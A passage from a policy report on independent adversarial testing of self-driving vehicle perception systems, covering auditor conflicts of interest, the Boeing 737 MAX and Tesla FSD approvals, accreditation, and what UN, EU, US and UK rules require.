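If *c* is 20%, the penalty has to be more than five times *V*, the value of the business. Random assignment makes this much easier to achieve because a developer that can't choose its tester can't reward leniency with another contract, so *V* falls towards zero.

### From smokestacks to stop signs

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors or countries. But when a developer hires its own AI tester, the financial conflict is much the same, and the tester has a similar temptation to skip expensive work. If the price of an adversarial test would not cover the computing and the experts' time, the test deserves the same suspicion as a 24,000-rupee audit.

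Back-checks, in which a second tester repeats the first one's work, are harder to use in adversarial testing of AI. Two honest auditors who measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar readings. But if a second tester finds a sticker that fools the AI and the first tester missed it, the first may have been dishonest, unskilled or unlucky, so cutting a tester's pay for every miss would punish all three alike.

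One solution is to plant a weakness. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An agency could give the tester several versions of a sign detector, one with a flaw the agency already knows about. If that flaw is about as hard to find as natural ones, a tester who misses it has probably not searched hard enough.

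Two testers who work separately can also give a rough estimate of what both have missed. If they find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> distinct weaknesses, with *m* on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one tester finds ten weaknesses and a second finds eight, including four of the first tester's ten. That suggests the second tester finds about 40% of all weaknesses, so the total is probably about 20. Together the testers have found 14, so about six remain undiscovered. Biologists use this method to count fish. Here it tends to underestimate the total, because testers who start from the same published attacks find the same easy weaknesses.

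Random assignment also requires enough testers. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, but far fewer organisations could attack a vehicle's perception system well. With only two or three candidates, a developer would soon know them all. The agency could still choose the tester and pay it from a fee charged to developers, which would remove much of the conflict of interest.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

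The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every detail of a new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing selected, paid and managed the members of its own staff who checked the design on the FAA's behalf.

The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Nobody had attacked the sensors, but the crashes show what can happen when a safety-critical system acts on a false input and certification doesn't catch the flaw.

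Majority staff of the House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months. The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blames Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The full report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes several cases in which Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA did not pass on important information. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

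In Boeing's own simulator testing, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA this test result.

Doing more of the work inside the FAA might not have been enough. The committee also found cases where FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. A public body can also lose its independence if its managers come to see the manufacturer as a customer.

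Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, gives those employees access to FAA advisers, and penalises managers who interfere with their work. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating decisions on critical design features.

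The Act kept delegation, and Boeing still pays the people who check its aircraft for the FAA. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made interference less likely, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and decisions about whom to furlough first.

### Tesla and the Dutch authority

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, is a public body with its own staff and test track. In April 2026 it approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which takes over many driving tasks but requires the driver to stay attentive. The approval applied only in the Netherlands at first, but RDW then asked the European Union to extend it to all member states.

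RDW's assessment took more than 18 months and included over 3,000 hours of testing and more than 1,000 test runs, on tracks and public roads, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system, and checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its data. The Dutch transport minister denied that RDW had based its decision on Tesla's statistics, according to Sterling's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*.

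Even so, Tesla had considerable influence over the review. A manufacturer can choose which national authority to approach for European approval, and pays that authority's costs. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla objected to a €365,000 invoice for five months of work and said it would not pay until it received an hour-by-hour account. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority "might adjust or reduce the required effort". Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an inspector travelling to witness the tests, and RDW offered to watch some remotely. Automotive World reports that Tesla spent about $30,000 to bring RDW staff to its engineering headquarters in California.

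Five experts on automated vehicle regulation read the correspondence for Reuters and were concerned about RDW's impartiality, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). RDW replied that contact with manufacturers is routine and does not compromise its independence. Some contact is necessary, since testers of a complex system have to talk to its engineers. The emails show pressure on the scope of the review and some concessions, but they don't prove that RDW reached the wrong conclusion.

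That conclusion is hard to judge because RDW has not released the evidence. In April, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but by June it was calling it "at least as safe". RDW published no data that would let an outsider check either claim. *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), a letter from the road-safety group European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), asked for the evidence six days after the approval.

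RDW says it must withhold its test results to protect manufacturers' commercial secrets, but it did not explain how the results would reveal any, according to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*. In April 2025, a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document, and said Tesla could not provide more information until they settled the matter. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, and RDW says it makes its own decisions about secrecy. Regulators in six other European countries also declined to release data on Full Self-Driving's testing or performance, for the same reason.

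Protecting trade secrets is a strong reason to withhold source code and model parameters but a weak reason to withhold results. If RDW reported that a car had stopped for 198 of 200 pedestrians, a competitor would learn very little about how to build such a car. Confidentiality also makes it easier for a manufacturer to share sensitive material with an authority, but RDW could keep that material confidential and still publish its test methods, pass rates and known weaknesses.

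RDW did report in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas equipped with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval, without "any relevant incidents". By the 3/*n* rule, that is consistent with up to one relevant incident per 8 million kilometres. Fatal crashes are much rarer than that, so the figure provides little evidence about their rate. RDW does not define "relevant" or state how much of the distance the cars drove with the system switched on.

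RDW's public account mentions busy traffic, many road types and extreme weather, but not adversarial inputs. RDW may have tested those too, but the public has no way to find out.

Authorities that Tesla had not chosen obtained important changes to its assisted driving system. France objected to how the system handled speed and monitored drivers, and announced its own tests. After pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened the monitoring and cut the maximum speed setting from 50% to 10% above the limit, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France now intends to vote for the system at a meeting on 15 December 2026. Rejection would invalidate the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already granted.

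### Technical services and hired auditors

In 2022 RDW designated UL, an American safety-testing company, as a technical service to audit and test vehicles under two United Nations regulations, R155 on cybersecurity and R156 on software updates. *UL designated for auditing and testing vehicle cybersecurity in the Netherlands* (Butcher, 2022) quotes an RDW director as saying that UL had worked with RDW to prepare both regulations. UL therefore knew the rules well, but it also already had a working relationship with the authority that would supervise it.

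Designation gives the authority some control over quality, because the authority can withdraw it. The financial conflict remains if manufacturers can choose which designated service to pay.

These assessments also focus on how a company manages risk. The British approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes R155 and R156 as "audit based" in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Manufacturers submit their management systems for assessment, and the agency interviews the people involved. An auditor could confirm that a company has a sound procedure for identifying threats without testing how its cars respond to an altered sign.

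In the United States, some developers commission audits voluntarily. Gatik, which develops driverless delivery trucks, promised to have outside experts examine its safety case before running the trucks with no one on board. It hired Edge Case Research, a safety engineering company, and TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification firm. According to Transport Topics' *Gatik AI Partners With Experts for Autonomous Safety Audit*, the audit covers software, hardware, staff training, maintenance and instructions for emergency services. The auditors were also to recheck test results from closed courses and public roads, and confirm that Gatik had followed its own test procedures.

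Gatik's audit goes well beyond a company's description of its own safety work, and Gatik deserves some credit for making a public commitment. But Gatik commissioned the audit and chose the auditors, and no authority made its launch depend on the result. Edge Case Research had also assigned staff to support Gatik's safety strategy in development, testing and engineering, so it could be reviewing work it had helped to shape. TÜV SÜD's role looks more clearly separate. The published description of the audit does not mention adversarial inputs.

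An authority can also give up too much control by negotiating the content of a test with the developer. *Independent validation will help AVs meet higher safety standards*, by Colford, proposed that regulators and developers work out the test scenarios together, starting with perhaps the 100 most common ones. Colford worked for a company that sells simulation software and had an interest in such tests. The proposal is sensible for tests that confirm a basic skill, such as merging onto a motorway. In an adversarial test, the developer should know the threat model but not the actual patterns, because it could train the system to resist those patterns while leaving it vulnerable to similar ones.

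### Why accreditation is not enough

A tester with no conflict of interest can still be bad at attacking neural networks. Tramèr and colleagues broke defences whose developers, though machine-learning researchers, had commonly tested them with ill-suited attacks. A general vehicle-testing laboratory could easily make the same mistake.

Agencies commonly look for accreditation, in which a national body checks a tester against an international standard. ISO/IEC 17025, which applies to testing and calibration laboratories, requires impartiality, trained staff, suitable equipment, valid methods and records that let someone else repeat the work. ISO/IEC 17020 applies to inspection bodies, which rely more on professional judgement. Its 2012 edition distinguishes bodies that are independent of the parties involved from those that inspect their own organisation's products.

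Both standards are useful, because a laboratory that loses track of which software version it tested can't produce a reliable result, even if its staff are skilled. But accreditation works best for tests with an established method, such as measuring a car's braking distance, where the assessor can check whether the laboratory follows it. Adaptive attacks have no fixed method, so a laboratory could follow a documented procedure, run AutoAttack with the correct settings, and still miss a weakness that an experienced attacker would find in a day.

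Agencies should therefore test the testers. ISO/IEC 17025 already calls for laboratories to compare their results with those of others where possible. For adversarial work, an agency could give each applicant the same set of models, some with planted flaws and some with defences that mask gradients, and score what the applicant finds. It should change the set regularly, since applicants will share what they remember. The agency should also ask who will do the work, because a firm's reputation may rest on two people who have since left.

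### Access and legal protection

Even an excellent tester needs the developer's cooperation. Besides giving white-box access, the developer can share what it knows about earlier failures, which helps the tester decide where to look. Before the test starts, the agency should settle the level of access and what happens if the developer delays or refuses it. Otherwise a developer could restrict access until the test period runs out and then present the lack of findings as a pass.

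Developers reasonably worry about leaks. A stolen model would help competitors and attackers, and a working attack pattern could endanger cars already on the road. The tester can reduce both risks by working on the developer's premises or on a locked-down computer supplied by the developer. A confidentiality agreement should cover the model and the details of working attacks for as long as they are dangerous. It should allow the tester to report every finding to the agency, and the agency to publish success rates and the limits of the test.

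Testers who work without the developer's consent face legal risks. Breaking into a car's software can violate computer misuse or copyright law. In the United States, copyright rules have exempted good-faith security research on vehicles since 2016, and the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith researchers with hacking. A manufacturer could still sue a researcher for breaking a software licence. Some researchers understandably avoid trouble by withholding names, as Wang and colleagues did with the car they found vulnerable, but this leaves the owners of that model uninformed. An agency that orders a test can give the tester written authority and require the developer to waive claims over work within the agreed scope. The tester also needs a closed track or the road authority's permission, since altering a real stop sign is dangerous and usually illegal.

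### What in-house testers do better

A developer's own team has advantages over any outside tester. It knows the system's history, has permanent access to the code and training data, and can attack every new version before release. If it finds a weakness, an engineer may have a repair to try the same day. An outside tester may have only a few weeks with one version, which the developer may replace soon afterwards. A strong in-house team would probably find more weaknesses than a weak outside tester.

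In-house testing can make a product safer without giving the regulator a reliable account of how safe it is. Boeing's simulator test revealed a dangerous delay years before the first crash, but the regulator never received the result.

For the shuttle, a mixed arrangement would therefore work best. The developer's team would run the broad search and hand over a log of every attack it tried, including the successful ones, and of the repairs that followed. A tester chosen by the city would run its own attacks before reading the log, so that the developer's assumptions did not limit its search. It would then repeat a random sample of the logged attacks.

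Suppose the log contains 1,000 attempts, and the developer has recorded ten successful attacks as failures. If the tester repeats 200 attempts chosen at random and can reproduce their true outcomes, the tester has about an 89% chance of catching at least one false entry (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). The sample can't reveal attacks that the developer left out of the log or never tried, so the tester has to do their own search first. AV STEP, a voluntary US programme proposed in 2025, would also combine a developer's own evidence with a review by an outside assessor.

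The city would still need someone, on its own staff or on loan from a national agency, who can read both sets of results and recognise a weak search. Otherwise it could not tell whether the tester it chose had done the job.

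## What do road-vehicle rules require?

Suppose the city asks its lawyers whether existing law protects shuttle passengers from a sticker that hides a stop sign. The lawyers would need to find out whether the law requires anyone to test against adversarial inputs, whether the tester must be independent, and whether the test must happen before deployment.

If the city is in the European Union, UN Regulation No. 155 on cybersecurity and EU Regulation 2022/1426 on driverless vehicles already apply to the shuttle. Both require an authority to check the vehicle before approving it, but neither expressly requires a test with adversarial inputs. An authority could probably demand one under either regulation, but a manufacturer could reasonably object.

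### Cybersecurity approval under UN Regulation No. 155

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts a forum where governments agree on common vehicle regulations. Countries that apply a regulation recognise each other's approvals under it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), or R155, covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one electronic control unit, a small computer that runs a function such as braking.

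A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning the processes it uses to find and treat risks. The certificate lasts up to three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test whether the protection works. The approval authority or its technical service checks the documents and tests a vehicle.

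The risk assessment has to cover every threat listed in an annex. Most of these threats involve electronic intrusion, such as tampered software updates, stolen encryption keys and viruses on USB sticks. The table matches attacks on perception and positioning with the closest annex entries.

| Attack | Closest entry in the annex | Mitigation in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite-navigation signals | Spoofed messages, with satellite navigation as an example | Verify that messages are authentic and intact |
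| A laser fired at a lidar sensor | Interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| Tampering with a sensor on the vehicle | Manipulating what a sensor collects, for instance by holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |
| Stickers on a real sign, or a poster that imitates one | None | None |

The annex covers some attacks on sensors, but its mitigations don't suit them very well. A receiver can't verify a civilian GPS signal that carries no proof of origin, and access controls don't stop a laser beam. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, R155 requires the manufacturer to use another appropriate one, such as checking the satellite position against inertial sensor readings.

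It is less clear whether R155 covers altered signs at all. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a sign threatens no component, because the camera and computer keep working as designed. The authority could reply that the annex lists using a magnet to change what a sensor measures as a threat, even though the magnet also leaves the electronics intact.

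The authority's second argument seems stronger. The risk assessment must include "any other relevant risk" besides those in the annex, and the authority must refuse approval if the assessment is not exhaustive. Researchers have published sticker attacks on sign readers since 2017, so a manufacturer would struggle to justify omitting them without explanation.

But the manufacturer might include the attack and rate the risk as low, which would make a test of it less likely. The authority or technical service tests a sample of the measures that the manufacturer documented, to confirm that they have been implemented, and focuses on risks that the assessment rated as high. Pavlitska and colleagues gave a high risk rating to a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road, so their assessment would make a test of that attack likely. A team that considered the sticker harder to use might rate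 the risk as medium, and the sample might then leave it out. If the manufacturer has no countermeasure, the tester has nothing to confirm. R155 does not require the tester to search for attacks that the manufacturer missed.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, a web page from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, shows what vehicle security testing commonly involves. The company's tools check how a vehicle handles encryption keys, send malformed messages over its internal network and try to break into its control units. AUTOCRYPT calls the malformed messages "adversarial conditions", but they have little to do with inputs designed to fool a sign-reading system. A city that sees "adversarial testing" in a report should therefore ask what the tester attacked.

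AUTOCRYPT sells compliance tools to manufacturers and says it is also an authorised technical service, which would allow it to test vehicles for an authority. It doesn't say whether it does both for the same client, which an authority would want to know. R155 lets the authority or technical service run the tests "in collaboration with the vehicle manufacturer", and does not require disclosure of who chose or paid the technical service.

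R155 requires staff with cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment, and cites ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 as example standards. An engineer could know all three thoroughly without having any experience of attacking neural networks.

An authority that wanted to add sticker tests would have to upload its methods and criteria to a database shared with authorities in other countries at least 14 days before it first granted an approval under them. The other authorities can comment. If the comments lead to a dispute, a UNECE working party agrees on a common interpretation, which every authority then has to follow. One authority could therefore make sticker tests standard practice, or it could have to drop them if the working party disagreed.

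After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. It must also notify the authority of any change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance, and the authority can ask for a further test report. Retraining the sign detector could make the shuttle much easier to fool, but the manufacturer would have to report this change under R155 only if it accepted that altered signs are a cybersecurity matter.

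### EU approval of driverless vehicles

The shuttle would also need approval for its automated driving system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, travel between fixed points, or park themselves. A small-series scheme exempts these vehicles from certain other approval rules if no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type are registered in the EU per year.

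The regulation treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a human driver in a comparable service. The manufacturer has to show that the system does not increase either the overall risk or the risk in any scenario relevant to safety.

The two comparisons can produce different results for adversarial inputs. Suppose human-driven shuttles injure ten people per ten million kilometres, while the driverless shuttle injures seven through ordinary mistakes and one because of altered signs. The driverless shuttle is safer overall, but human drivers can still read a stickered stop sign and nearly always stop, whereas the shuttle in the earlier example stopped on only 14 of 20 approaches. If altered signs count as a relevant scenario, the shuttle fails the second comparison.

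The manufacturer selects the scenarios, and the authority checks that they provide reasonable coverage. An authority that wanted to include altered signs would have good support in the text:

- The system has to detect traffic signs and respond to them appropriately.
- Operational safety, as the regulation defines it, covers missed detections, disturbances from infrastructure, and foreseeable misuse by other road users.
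- Critical scenarios include unexpected conditions with "an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", so a manufacturer can't exclude an attack merely because it is rare.

The clauses on deliberate attacks are less helpful. The manufacturer's analysis has to cover "intentional tampering of the ADS", but a road sign is not part of the automated driving system (ADS). The analysis also has to cover cybersecurity threats, but the regulation relies on the R155 analysis for these, and R155 doesn't list altered signs. A safety team could therefore leave stickers on signs to the security team, which could answer that no electronic component is under threat. The same gap exists between the ISO standards for safety and security.

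One clause could help to close this gap by requiring the manufacturer's safety management system to include effective communication between the departments responsible for safety and cybersecurity. An auditor could ask both departments who is responsible for altered road signs and compare their answers.

### What the EU tests can show

After studying the documents, the authority asks for tests that its technical service performs or witnesses. The authority checks a selection of functions on a track and may add scenarios beyond those in the regulation. It must also check some situations that are critical for perception, such as a hard-to-detect object. A stop sign with a sticker designed to fool the system would be a suitable test.

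It matters a lot whether the technical service performs an adversarial test or only witnesses it. An inspector who watches a manufacturer measure braking distance can see nearly everything that matters. In an adversarial test, though, the manufacturer searches for a pattern on a computer weeks before anyone drives. If it chose a weak pattern, the inspector would see the shuttle stop at the sign and have little reason to suspect a problem with the test.

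The authority must also use artificial signals to simulate a fault in an individual unit and check how the system reacts. A tester could use the same method to remove a stop sign from the detector's output and see whether the map or another sensor still makes the shuttle stop. This would show how much damage a successful attack could do, but not how easily an attacker could fool the detector. It takes much less work than searching for stickers that fool the detector, and requires little expertise in attacking AI.

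Some of the documents the regulation requires are a poor fit for neural networks. The manufacturer must list every input to the system, along with each input's working range and its effect on the system's behaviour. An engineer can do this for a wheel-speed sensor, but nobody can usefully describe how each colour value in a camera picture affects a neural network. The manufacturer can enter "camera image" and explain what the network is for, but the authority would learn almost nothing from this about adversarial robustness. The manufacturer must also document its data processing if the system keeps learning in use, but not if the network stops learning before sale.

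The manufacturer can keep its confidential safety analysis in-house, as long as the authority can inspect it, for example at the company's engineering site. The same arrangement would suit white-box testing. But the clause refers to the analysis, not the model, so an authority that wants white-box access should ask for it explicitly.

An attack would be hard to detect later from the data the rules require. The system has to record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres, failures and lane changes, with the time, position and software version. If the shuttle misses a stop sign and drives on without a collision or an emergency manoeuvre, it may record nothing. The required data do not include camera images. A manufacturer may choose to record more, and the city could require this in its contract.

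### Self-parking cars

In March 2026 the European Commission lifted the 1,500-vehicle limit on cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds technical requirements for these cars, including a maximum speed of 30 km/h. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can require extra scenarios.

In one test, the car has to stop for an object placed in its path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The manufacturer specifies that road user, and so influences how hard its own test is. An authority should at least ask whether the object is as small as a toddler.

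Another clause comes closer to addressing adversarial inputs. It requires any information the parking system relies on from outside the vehicle to be available, compatible and secure. Such systems may use markers in the parking area to work out where they are. An authority could reasonably interpret "secure" to include protection against someone moving or altering a marker. The clause covers only parking systems, so it wouldn't protect the shuttle on a public street.

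### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 UNECE's forum adopted two parallel rules for automated driving. The first, UN Regulation No. 185 (R185), is for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's approvals. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The other is a Global Technical Regulation (GTR). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists it as No. 26. According to AUTOCRYPT, countries can apply the GTR through either type approval or self-certification.

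UN News (2026) reports that the new rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the automated driving system, and to use test environments, including simulators, that meet strict credibility criteria. Manufacturers must also submit a safety case and monitor their vehicles after deployment. Japan's representative said at a March 2026 session, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the drafts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also treats the safety case as central to the draft GTR and notes that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

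A safety case has an advantage for adversarial testing because it can cover current attacks, whereas manufacturers would soon train their systems to resist any sticker prescribed by law. But a manufacturer can write a long and careful safety case without mentioning altered signs, and a reviewer without experience of adversarial attacks may not notice the omission.

The credibility criteria could help authorities reject simulators unsuitable for adversarial tests. Monitoring after deployment will probably help less, because a missed sign may leave no record and a pattern of accidents appears only after the attack has hurt people.

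The new rules seem unlikely to close the gap for altered signs. The UN's public accounts of their main elements do not mention adversarial inputs, and AUTOCRYPT describes the GTR's approach to cybersecurity as consistent with R155. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, is also about electronics. It would have manufacturers report "any cybersecurity threat identified" to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, whereas an earlier version mentioned only compromised units. Reporting threats before they cause harm is an improvement, but a sign altered with stickers is not obviously a threat to a control unit.

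The United Nations' formal notification of R185 (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, R185 will enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027, so in December 2026 no authority can yet approve a vehicle under it. The notification settles a disagreement between two other sources. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* expected R185 to enter into force within about a month. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, expected late 2026 or early 2027.

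The guidance for manufacturers and authorities will come even later. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records that the forum may adopt it in March 2027. Authorities could receive their first applications before they have agreed guidance on what evidence to expect. Governments could also use the delay to add altered signs to the guidance, which would be much easier than amending the regulation.

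Under mutual recognition, it matters which authority grants an approval, as it did for Tesla in the Netherlands. At a session in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the requirements for an authority's competence also apply to authorities that accept another country's approval. Britain's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. That is reasonable, since otherwise every country would need its own team of specialists, but it means that passengers in many countries may depend on how well one authority understands attacks on AI.

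According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Germany asked in May 2026 what happens to vehicles on the road if their manufacturer closes down and can no longer meet its duties after deployment. This is a serious question for adversarial inputs because nobody would be left to retrain the vehicles' sign detectors against newer attacks.

### The United States

Under US self-certification, no federal approval step exists at which a regulator could demand an adversarial test, and the United Nations Global Technical Regulation (GTR) does not change this by itself. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, explains how countries adopt the GTR. Each country that has signed the underlying 1998 agreement is expected to start bringing some or all of the GTR into its national rules.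 A country that decides it can't do so must give its reasons in writing.

NHTSA asked for public comments and supporting data on the draft in January 2026. It asked whether the requirements were feasible and useful, whether they conflicted with US safety standards, and how they would affect innovation. Its summary of the draft lists the safety management system, test environments, the safety case and monitoring, but not cybersecurity.

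In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which an independent assessor would have reviewed each participating company's safety case. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in 2026.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, contains clauses on safety cases and cybersecurity. A safety case is of limited use to the public if no outsider examines it. A narrow definition of cybersecurity can also leave out altered road signs, as R155's does. Lawmakers could avoid that gap by defining an attack to include deliberate changes to what a vehicle's sensors detect.

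### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before a vehicle may legally drive itself. The vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. As under the EU rules, the comparison with people is useful because a careful driver stops at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a vehicle that doesn't stop falls below the standard. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to secondary legislation, so the government could require an adversarial test without a new Act.

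China supported the UN work but is also writing its own rules. Its representative told the January 2026 session that the national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. A manufacturer that sells in both Europe and China may therefore have to meet whichever rule is stricter on each point.

### How the rules compare

The table shows the rules as of December 2026. "Can ask" means that an authority has a reasonable legal basis for requiring the test but no duty to require it.

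| Rules | Must anyone test against adversarial inputs? | Must the tester be independent? | Must testing happen before deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN R155 | Not expressly, but the authority can ask | Partly: the authority or technical service tests a sample, possibly with the manufacturer | Yes |
| EU 2022/1426 | Not expressly, but the authority can ask | Partly: the technical service performs or only witnesses the tests | Yes |
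| UN R185, from about 30 January 2027 | The UN's public accounts mention no such test | Partly: manufacturers test, and an authority reviews the evidence | Yes |
| UN GTR No. 26 | The UN's public accounts mention no such test | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
| US federal self-certification | No | No | No federal approval step |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Not in the Act, but secondary legislation could require it | The government grants authorisation, and the Act leaves the details to secondary legislation | The vehicle needs authorisation first |

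## What do the rules for aviation, rail and other safety systems require?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act explicitly requires developers to address adversarial inputs, which none of the vehicle rules do. This requirement does not apply directly to cars, aircraft or trains, although people often assume it does. Aviation and railway regulators have not yet decided how to approve AI for safety-critical work. Medicine has the closest thing to an independent adversarial test before use.

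### What Article 15 asks for

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act turns some ethical principles into binding requirements for high-risk AI systems. Two groups of systems count as high-risk. The first is AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as keeping road traffic or the electricity supply safe. The second is AI that is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product.

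The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting their vulnerabilities. This fits a stickered stop sign much better than R155, the UN's cybersecurity regulation for vehicles, because the sticker changes the sign reader's output and Article 15 doesn't require a threat to an electronic component. Article 15 also lists attacks that developers must take measures against "where appropriate", including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

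A developer could comply without a demanding test. Article 15 of the Act requires measures against attacks, but it sets no threat model, test method or success rate, and the words "where appropriate" let a developer argue that an attack is unrealistic. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the system was tested. But without an agreed way to measure robustness, a developer could report results for blurred or noisy pictures, and a buyer would learn little about the worst case.

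What Article 15 requires in practice will depend on technical standards, because a developer that follows a harmonised (officially recognised) standard is presumed to comply. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity that covers adversarial examples and is meant to give objective criteria for judging whether a defence is adequate. It has been out for comment since May 2026. If the final version calls for adaptive attacks under a stated threat model, Article 15 will effectively require serious adversarial testing. If it accepts a documented procedure instead, an assessor could approve a system that nobody has seriously attacked.

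The European standards body ETSI has already published a more general standard, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), numbered EN 304 223. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, except those that academics build only for research. The standard grew out of a British code of practice from January 2025, which calls for security testing before deployment and recommends independent testers with skills relevant to the AI system. That is close to what the shuttle's city would want, but the code is voluntary.

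The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital elements, could provide a way around Article 15. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The regulation's preamble limits this to requirements covered by the manufacturer's declaration of conformity. An authority should therefore check that the declaration addresses adversarial inputs, not only matters such as encryption and software updates.

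### When an outside body has to check

Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments set out the types of system for which the provider needs one.

| AI system | Who assesses it against Article 15 |
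|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as the safety of road traffic management | The provider alone |
| Safety components of lifts, cable cars, medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |
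| Safety components of road vehicles, aircraft, trains, marine equipment and machinery (Section B of Annex I) | Nobody, because Article 15 does not apply directly |

If a city buys a camera system that keeps a traffic light red while someone is crossing, Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies, but the provider checks its own compliance. The Commission can later require a notified body to check such systems.

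The amendments confirm that adding AI to a Section A product does not automatically require an outside assessor. If the law covering the product lets a manufacturer skip the notified body by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so, provided it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Even when a notified body is involved, it might never attack the system. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body first examines the provider's documents and can ask for more evidence or tests. It runs its own tests only if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request.

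This order works well when a product's test results are easy to judge, but it is poorly suited to catching a weak adversarial search. A search that is too weak to find a system's faults produces the same reassuring report as a search of a robust system. The notified body would have to notice the weakness from the documents, and some of the best checks for gradient masking require access to the model, which the body doesn't yet have.

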